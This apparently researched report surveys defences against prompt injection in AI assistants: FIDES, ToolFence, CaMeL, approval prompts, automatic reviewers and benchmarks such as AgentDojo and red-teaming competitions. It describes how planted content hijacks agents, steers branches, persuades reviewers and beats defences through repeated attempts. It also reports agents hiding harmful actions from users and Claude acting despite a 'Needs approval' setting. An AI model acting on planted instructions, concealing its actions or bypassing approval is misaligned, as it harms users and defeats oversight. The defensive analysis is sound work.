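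When the planner must know what an email contains before it can choose its next step, FIDES lets the reading model answer in a fixed format. If the question is whether an email requests a meeting, the answer is yes or no, which gives an attacker one bit of influence. The label records the format along with the origin, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. The version the researchers tested did not include these fixed formats, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

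The figures below are for GPT-4o. The middle columns give the share of tasks that each agent finished when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Tools withdrawn after outside content | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

FIDES completes more tasks than the simpler rule allows, but still far fewer than an unprotected agent. Averaged over the four groups, the unprotected agent finished 84% of tasks, the agent that lost its tools 42%, and FIDES 50%. Costa and colleagues also ran FIDES with the policy checks switched off. Separating the models still stopped most of the attacks, but 21 got through because the planner could open the variables and read them. The policy checks stopped those attacks when switched on.

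The zero warrants some caution because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This keeps the experiment clean, but someone who deploys an assistant doesn't get a list of where attackers will write.

### ToolFence

ToolFence leaves the ordinary loop in place, so the model that chooses the calls still reads outside content and may be hijacked. The defence is a monitor in front of the tools. Before the task starts, an isolated model that sees only the user's request and the tools' specifications writes a list of permitted calls. For every sensitive argument, the list states where the value must come from:

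- an exact value in the user's request, such as "$100";
- a particular field that a named tool has returned during this session, such as the payee on the bill.

Arguments that carry no authority, such as a subject line, are unrestricted. Each permission can be used only a limited number of times, normally once for a payment. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the list of permissions. If a call isn't covered, a second isolated model reviews it and may add a permission.

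For the registration form, the list might require the recipient to be an address in the practice's email. This works only if the allowed source is narrow enough. If the rule accepts any address the mail tool has returned, it will also accept one from the attacker's email.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. Besides AgentDojo and ASB, they used MCPTox, where the attacker plants instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads instructions over several records that the agent encounters during a long task. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max, an Alibaba model.

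| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | With CaMeL | With ToolFence | Tasks finished, undefended | With CaMeL | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 43% | 64% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 72% | 45% | 67% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67% | 44% | 65% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62% | 40% | 61% |

ToolFence was also tested on ASB with individual parts removed, using a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the rules about where arguments come from raised attack success from 5.1% to 24%, while the agent completed hardly any more tasks. Removing only the reviewer left attack success about the same but reduced the share of tasks the agent finished under attack from 44% to 36%.

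The comparison with CaMeL comes from ToolFence's developers, and other sources report better figures for CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL finished 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed for succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67%. CaMeL's planning model must write a correct program without seeing any data, so the choice of model probably accounts for much of the spread. An organisation would need to test CaMeL with its own model to learn how much it would reduce task completion.

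These defenses also slow the agent down. Li and colleagues found that, on 200 AgentDojo cases, the undefended agent took an average of 6.3 seconds, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 81.7 for CaMeL.

### Requests that leave the decision to someone else

Requests like "Do what this email asks", which caused trouble for Progent and Sapien, are also hard for these systems because a planner that can't read the email can't choose the action. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks in AgentDojo depend on data in this way, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks these by design.

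Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that a mail and calendar assistant needs to base its choice of actions on outside content. The 5% figure supports this view for office work. Someone who wants an assistant to handle bills will run into the limit much more often.

FIDES can give the reading model a fixed list of actions to choose from, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. A planted instruction may make the model choose the wrong action but can't add a new one, so a designer can keep dangerous actions off the list. ToolFence's reviewer is more flexible, since it can approve a step nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and asks the agent to enter it. But the reviewer is also a language model, and attackers can mislead it. Li and colleagues attribute part of ToolFence's 29.4%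 on AgentLAB to attackers who made a harmful step look necessary for the job, which led the reviewer to approve overly broad permissions.

All three systems trust the user's own words, but those words can include content from an attacker. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord. No record of origins can catch this, because the number did come from the user. Tallam and Miller propose screening each request for suspicious links and phrases, which may catch careless attacks but wouldn't catch a plausible request like this one.

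### False content in permitted values

A label records where a value came from, but not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES's reading model return an empty summary, which the planner would then send to the right person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the user replies to the attacker and planted text makes the assistant hide private data in the reply in a form the user can't see.

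If the labels are right, the second condition of the general rule keeps the hidden data from reaching the attacker, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader. To prevent the empty summary, a designer could require that the text, as well as the recipient, come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could never send a summary of anyone else's email.

False values do more damage when the assistant clicks and types on a screen instead of calling named tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. A call to `send_email` has a clear meaning that a policy can address, but a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it must write a plan with a branch for every situation it can foresee. The average AgentDojo plan has about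 five tool calls and four branches, while the plans in this paper had about 41 calls and 40 branches. At best, the agent kept 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

Planted instructions could not add a step to these plans. But a misleading picture on a web page could make the reading model report something false, and the agent then took a branch that suited the attacker, such as one leading to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and expect any defence against it to work only some of the time. They left out CaMeL's data policies, which have little to check when every action is a click. The risk of branch steering is a reason to give an assistant separate tools for mail and calendar rather than a logged-in browser.

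Data can also leak through the assistant's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* considers a plan in which the assistant queries the reading model and takes one of two branches depending on the answer. If planted text makes the answer depend on a private note, the branch the assistant takes reveals something about the note, even though no labelled data has gone anywhere. Costa and colleagues accept this gap in FIDES. To close it, the system would have to forbid almost every visible action after reading anything secret. An attacker would learn little each time, so the gap matters most for short secrets and for tasks that run repeatedly.

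### Who writes the labels and policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is not solved, and they list the need to specify and maintain policies as a weakness of CaMeL. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's system for managing permissions. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of connected services will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

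Labeling mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployable version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. If a developer forgot to label a new tool's data, outside content would therefore pass as the user's own.

The developer can do much of the work just once. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three generic policies. They also suggest that software could label email automatically. The sender and recipients would be the permitted readers, and mail servers can already check whether a message comes from the domain it claims. With that check, a household assistant could accept the address of a practice the user has dealt with before and stop only for new ones. ToolFence saves more labour by having a model write the rules for each request, but as in Progent, those rules may be too narrow or too loose.

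An assistant can follow a correct policy and still make a bad decision. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because outsiders could write them. GPT-4o never looked at them, judged one payment suspicious from the amount alone, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because GPT-4o had used only trusted data.

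### The case for better-trained models

The alternative to a checker is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. Nobody then has to label data or write policies, and the assistant can still do what an email asks when the user wants it to. A well-trained model may also resist an instruction to falsify a summary, which a policy about recipients cannot prevent.

Li and colleagues' tests offer some support. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 15.5% to 3.4% with StruQ and 1.5% with SecAlign. The model finished 50% of ordinary tasks with StruQ and 48% with SecAlign, compared with 60% before training, 57.5% with ToolFence and 37% with CaMeL. On AgentLAB's long tasks, 82% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model, compared with 46% with SecAlign, 38% with ToolFence and 40% with CaMeL. The enforced systems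 therefore did only a little better than SecAlign against patient attackers.

The main argument against relying on training is that it often fails when attackers adapt. Narisetty and colleagues describe how a team led by Nasr attacked 12 published defences that use training, prompting or filtering. Published results for most of them showed almost no successful attacks, but the team got past most of them more than 90% of the time by designing attacks for each defence. Repeated attempts also help attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which show attackers' success rate rising from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred.

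Enforcement systems haven't yet been shown to withstand attacks adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour enforcement themselves, point out that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems on fixed sets of attacks, and that trained defences looked so strong because they were tested the same way. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, the policy checker from Shi and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handmade attack on one weak model, and they say that the test doesn't settle the matter.

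An adaptive attacker can keep trying new wording against a trained model, but better wording doesn't help against a check that refuses unknown recipients. The attacker instead needs a wrong label, a policy that is too loose, a reviewer who can be persuaded, or a harmful use of a permitted value. The AgentLAB results show that these openings exist, but a developer can look for them and close them one at a time, and fixing a wrong label works against every attacker who would have used it.

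This makes enforcement the better choice for actions that can do serious harm and that the user's request clearly defines, such as sending the registration form, paying a bill or opening a window. For the inbox summary, the designer has to rely on the model, because no label shows whether a summary is fair. A better model also helps an enforced system, since the planner has to work with data it can't see. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES finished 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, under the same policies.

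## When to ask the user before the assistant acts

If the address for the registration form comes from an email, a system like CaMeL holds the outgoing message and asks the user whether to send it. The user may have information the software lacks, such as whether the practice asked for a form. But if an attacker supplied the address and the user clicks "yes" without reading, the attacker still gets the form.

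The value of asking therefore depends on how often users refuse harmful requests. Let c(a) be the chance that the user refuses action a when an attacker is behind it. If the host asks before every action, the expected harm of one attempted hijack becomes roughly

expected harm = Σ p(a) × (1 − c(a)) × h(a)

where p(a) is now the chance that the attempt makes the assistant propose the action, and h(a) is still the harm. Blocking an action removes its term from the sum. Asking removes only the fraction c(a), which can be small.

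### How often people refuse a harmful request

Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful.

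A study closer to the household assistant gave a better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for mail, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions it proposed over one day, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

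Asking the user leaves 86% of the expected harm when c is 0.14 and 40% when c is 0.6. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants also had reason to stay alert, because seven of the 18 actions they saw were questionable. Real hijacks are rare, so daily use is more like the coding test in that respect. Neither study measured how often people refuse actions requested by a planted email, and some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were arguably helpful. For example, 88% of the participants who were asked about every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

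Users are also poor judges of their own attention. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described checking an agent's work less carefully, but often hadn't noticed at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had switched off approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

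### Deciding which actions need approval

Because people refuse less as prompts accumulate, every unnecessary question weakens the necessary ones. The host should settle as many cases as it can without asking. For each call the assistant proposes, a designer could have it work through these steps:

1. If the task doesn't need the action, refuse it.
2. If the user can undo the action completely, nobody else will see or feel its effects, and a mistake would cost little, carry it out and notify the user.
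3. If a mistake could cost more than the user can bear, leave the action for the user to do by hand.
4. If the user specified the action and its important details, and no outside content influenced them, carry it out. The request was already the approval.
5. Otherwise, ask.

The origin labels used in information-flow control can supply the answer to step 4. The table applies the procedure to the household assistant.

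| Proposed action | Can the user undo it? | Who is affected | Cost of a mistake | Role of outside content | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the dentist appointment to a private calendar | Yes | The user | A wasted trip | An email gave the time | Act and notify |
| Send the form to an address the user typed | No | One recipient | Private details leak | None | Act |
| Send the form to an address from an email | No | One recipient | Private details leak | An email gave the address | Ask |
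| Open a window if the forecast is dry | The window yes, a burglary no | The household | A burglary | A web page gave the forecast | Ask |
| Open a window while summarising mail | The window yes, a burglary no | The household | A burglary | Not needed for the task | Refuse |
| Forward a login code | No | Whoever receives it | A stolen account | Any | Leave to the user |

Users seem to care about similar things. In a student study, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), participants had little desire to confirm the task with the highest stakes, but they did want to confirm one with an irreversible effect that other people could see. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which property mattered most. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people also want to know whether an action matches their intention and whether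 they can work out afterwards what happened.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, uses pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Three people labelled its 156 scenarios. A majority wanted the agent to act in 69 and to ask for approval in 71. The scenarios are designed to test this decision, so an agent would probably need to ask less often in everyday work.

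The benchmark also separates asking for approval from asking for a missing fact. If the assistant has found two addresses for the practice, it should ask which one is correct, not "May I send the form?" The host should still check the answer before anything goes out.

### Forms of approval

Asking the user to approve each action gives them the most detail but interrupts them most often. Approving a whole plan takes one decision and seems to get more attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that people detect attacks in plans. A plan made before the assistant reads its mail can't include an address it hasn't found yet. For the dentist request, the user could approve the plan at the start and the address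 once the assistant finds it.

With standing approval, the user sets a rule in advance. Yan tested this with 35 participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. These participants blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, a worse result than with a question about every action.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and they couldn't have known this when they set the rules. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The study was a short simulation with no real money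 or data at risk.

Some standing approvals begin with a click on "always allow". According to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that outside content can influence which reusable permissions a coding agent requests. The host should therefore offer the narrowest useful rule, such as one that allows sending one form to one address until tonight, even if the assistant requested a broader one.

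Users also need a way to take the permission back. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June of that year. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopening the old session restored it.

Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, but hasn't tested one. Even sending an email is reversible for a minute if the host holds the message that long. But with a countdown, silence counts as consent, which may be acceptable for a user who is watching the screen but not for one who is asleep or away from the phone.

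Telling the user afterwards and offering an undo button interrupts them least. This suits the dentist appointment, because the user can delete the entry before anyone else sees it. It doesn't suit the form. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows a coding agent what each command has changed and lets the agent reverse it. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly damaged files, 35% of runs ended in harm with the system, compared with 72% without it. On a second set of tasks, which included leaks, the figures were 21% with the system and 20% without it. The researchers point out that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. A person with an undo button might be better than the agent at noticing damage, but couldn't recall the credential either.

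Many agents give the user even less chance to intervene. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that they typically worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result.

### What a confirmation must show

A good confirmation prompt states the exact action, who or what it will affect, the data involved, and where the request and its details came from. Ordinary software must build this prompt from the actual call, because if the model writes it, planted text can influence the wording, and the user may approve something different from what the host executes.

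A bad confirmation for the registration form would be a message in the chat such as "Everything is ready for your dentist visit. Shall I finish up?", with buttons for "Yes" and "Always". It names neither the file nor the recipient. A better one could look like this:

```
SEND ONE FILE BY EMAIL
File:     registration_form.pdf   [view the file]
To:       reception@dental-practice.example
Task:     your request at 09:02
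Address:  taken from an email that arrived at 08:12
          You have never written to this sender.
[Send once]   [Don't send]
```

The line about the sender is probably the most useful, because it gives the user a reason to check the address against an old letter or the practice's website. The link to the file also matters, because planted text could distort a model's summary.

For the window, "Run your fresh air routine?" would be a poor question, because the user can't tell which window will open or why the assistant is asking. The host could show this instead:

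```
OPEN ONE WINDOW
Window:   bedroom, ground floor
Task:     your request at 09:40 to air the room if it stays dry
Forecast: dry until 18:00, from a weather website
Note:     your phone is away from home
[Open once]   [Keep closed]
```

The user may want the room aired, but not while the flat is empty. An assistant given only the request and the weather would miss this.

When asking for permission, the assistant should explain what a technical command will do, not just show it. Uninformative permission prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports. For example, an assistant may ask to run a setup script without saying what the script will do.

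SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) found that when Gemini obtained consent through conversation, a user's "yes" could count as consent to something the user had not understood. The security company reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025, after Google had strengthened its defences against the calendar attacks. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the problem, and SafeBreach published its study on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside the research.

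A better classifier can block more attacks of this kind, but it doesn't make clearer which action a spoken "yes" approves. For sensitive actions, the host should tie consent to one exact call, display that call itself, and ask again if any detail changes. A voice assistant could send the confirmation to the user's phone and wait. A driver would then have to stop before approving a request to open a window at home, which is a reasonable inconvenience.

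### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate model that checks each proposed action in place of the user. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

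This comparison favours the reviewer, because Anthropic chose commands whose danger was clear from the text. Wu and colleagues tested commands that looked harmless but ran a tool with a hidden fault, such as a deployment program that also overwrote the source code. With auto mode, 63% of these tasks ended in harm. This fell to 7% when the researchers kept the same agent and reviewing model but had the reviewer run each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and examine the effects before deciding. A similar reviewer that received no report of the effects also blocked 62% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

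Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to run auto mode's checks, so their result doesn't directly measure Anthropic's product. They also ran each task only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. But the problem is general, because no reviewer can judge effects it has no information about.

A household assistant has narrow tools, so its calls are easier to review than a coding agent's commands. However, the host can't test sending an email or opening a window in an isolated copy, because any harm happens when the email is sent or the window opens.

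The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer. In a separate test with attacks designed to find weaknesses in auto mode's reviewer, auto mode still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

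Another group in Yan's study had a model that approved routine actions and sent the others to the user. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Asking the user can therefore let through an action that the model correctly flagged. When an action does not serve the task, the reviewer should block it instead of asking.

Some researchers instead train a model to predict what a particular user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a method that is 85.1% accurate, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). About one prediction in seven is therefore wrong. Even a correct prediction can be unsafe, because if the user has been approving everything, the model may learn to do the same.

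### Whether approval is a real safeguard

Wang, Li and Tian argue that human participation is necessary. A request such as "sort out my dentist visit" leaves out some of what the user wants, and a better model can't recover information that nobody gave it. A model that reviews the assistant's actions may also be vulnerable to the same planted text as the assistant. Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of 21 products asked for approval while the assistant was working, and that none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

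That survey describes April 2026, and industry practice has since moved away from approval prompts. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although its published safety figures come only from Claude Code. The popularity of approval prompts is therefore a weak argument for using them. The argument about missing information still holds, but only for questions whose answers depend on something the user knows.

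The opposing view is that prompts mainly shift responsibility to users. Anthropic writes that prompts place the "review burden on users", who may face hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, but Yan, who received no company funding, found a related problem. Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

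Approval settings don't always make an assistant ask first. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the only way to stop this was to block the tool.

Better design can make human checks more effective. Wang, Li and Tian point to browser security warnings, which users once routinely ignored. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording and showed them less often. Supervision can also help against deception. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative website designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, so they could miss problems away from the agent's path.

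Asking the user to approve the registration form is a useful safeguard if the user sees the address, learns that it came from a new sender, and has few other requests to review that day. If the assistant tries to open windows while summarizing an inbox, the host already has enough information to refuse without asking. A vendor that asks anyway gives the attacker another chance and makes the user partly responsible for the result. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that advice fits its own experiment only if such reviews are rare and the person has time to read.

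## Testing whether a permission design holds

The household assistant now has fewer tools, a checker on their arguments, and a confirmation prompt for the few actions that need one. Its designer can test this design in two ways. In a success-rate test, the tester attacks the assistant many times and counts how often the attack succeeds. In an assumed-hijack test, the tester assumes that an attacker already controls everything the model writes, and lists the worst actions that the permissions still allow.

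### How AgentDojo counts a hijack

Many of the defence results given so far come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich. Its simulated accounts contain invented data, with gaps where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each of the four sets of accounts has a list of user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and a list of attacker tasks, which are things an attacker might want done. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker task for the same set of accounts.

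| Accounts | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the first version. Researchers have since added attacker tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs.

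In one pair, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the attack text somewhere the agent will read it while doing the user's task. When the agent has finished, a short program checks the accounts to see whether it sent the code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might also fool another language model.

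The results come as three fractions:

usefulness without attack = user tasks completed / user tasks tried, with nobody attacking

usefulness under attack = pairs where the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker / all pairs

attack success rate = pairs where the agent achieves the attacker's goal / all pairs

A tester needs all three. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An assistant that abandons the summary because a planted email looks suspicious hasn't been hijacked either, but anyone who can send it an email can stop it from working.

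The attack success rate can also be low because the agent is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, agents that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is partly because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task even after accepting the instruction. If so, upgrading to a more capable model could make an assistant more dangerous unless the new model is also better at resisting attacks.

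Even the software that runs the benchmark affects the score. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a test library hosted by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a 31.4% attack success rate for GPT-4o, while AgentDojo's own leaderboard lists 47.7% for the same model and attack. GPT-4o was about equally useful in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were closer, at 8.5% and 7.3% respectively. A gap of a few points between two products therefore means little unless the same people tested both with the same software.

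### New attacks and repeated attempts

AgentDojo comes with a few standard attacks, but its developers intended others to add new ones. CAISI's experiment, published in January 2025, shows why new attacks are needed. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time had one of the best records on the benchmark, and the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks.

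The new attacks also worked on the chat, travel and banking accounts, although the team had written them for the office, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system. The model is long out of date, and neither figure applies to a current product. It still matters, though, that the 11% measured resistance to attacks already in circulation, and that a few people targeting a particular model could do far better.

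CAISI also found that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once can succeed later without any change.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

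1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, the figure given earlier for a hundred planted emails.

CAISI's figures show that real attempts are not independent. The average success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded by then. Averaging across tasks explains some of this gap. In an extreme case where four of the five tasks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did, the average would stay at 80% however long the attacker continued.

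The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite flatten in the same way. They are 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred, where the formula would give 99%. For ten attempts, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 33.6%, where the formula would give 38%. A model that has resisted an attack on one task will probably resist it again, so each further attempt adds less than the first.

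An attacker who learns from failure can instead raise the success rate by changing the attack after each refusal, then using a version that works on everyone. The user can also interrupt the series by noticing the odd emails and blocking the sender. For a decision about a real assistant, a success rate measured at 100 attempts is therefore much better evidence than one calculated by applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

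### Competitions between attackers

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has held two large public competitions for attackers, with support from UK AISI and several AI developers. The earlier one ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each model.

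Many of those successes were not hijacks, because participants could also play the user and attack the agent directly. Direct attacks succeeded at a rate of 5.7% and indirect ones at 27.1%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. That is about four times the 3% obtained by dividing the 60,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts. The paper divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which probably explains the difference. Quoting either rate without its denominator could therefore mislead readers about how often attacks succeeded.

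The later competition tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

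Only half a percent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The scenarios covered agents for coding, for operating a screen, and for using tools such as email, shopping and home automation. Overall, attempts succeeded most often against agents with tools like the household assistant's, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for screen use and 2.5% for coding.

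For most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Concealment matters for an email leak that the user might otherwise discover in time. But a burglar can use a window the assistant opened whether or not the assistant later admits it, so the 16% figure is the relevant one for that attack.

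Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while ordinary attackers have to guess. But the rates also count beginners' failed drafts, and a finished attack succeeds much more often. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba.

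In the reruns, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor can therefore easily report an attack success rate near zero by testing a strong model with attacks that beat weak ones, but that rate shows very little about what a skilled attacker could do.

### A test with real tools

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, from March 2026, found much higher rates. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 with 122 real tools for email, files, travel, databases and cloud servers, rather than the simplified functions most benchmarks use. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 attacks, giving each attack a plausible reason that fit the context. The researchers paired each request with five randomly chosen attacks, making 500 cases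 per model in each of two settings.

When agents planned first instead of choosing each step as they went, the average attack success rate fell from 90.55% to 79.05%, although DeepSeek-V3's rate rose slightly from 85.8% to 87.8%. The agents were most easily led into minor sabotage, such as mislabelling unfinished work. They more often asked for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting servers, but most of those attacks succeeded too.

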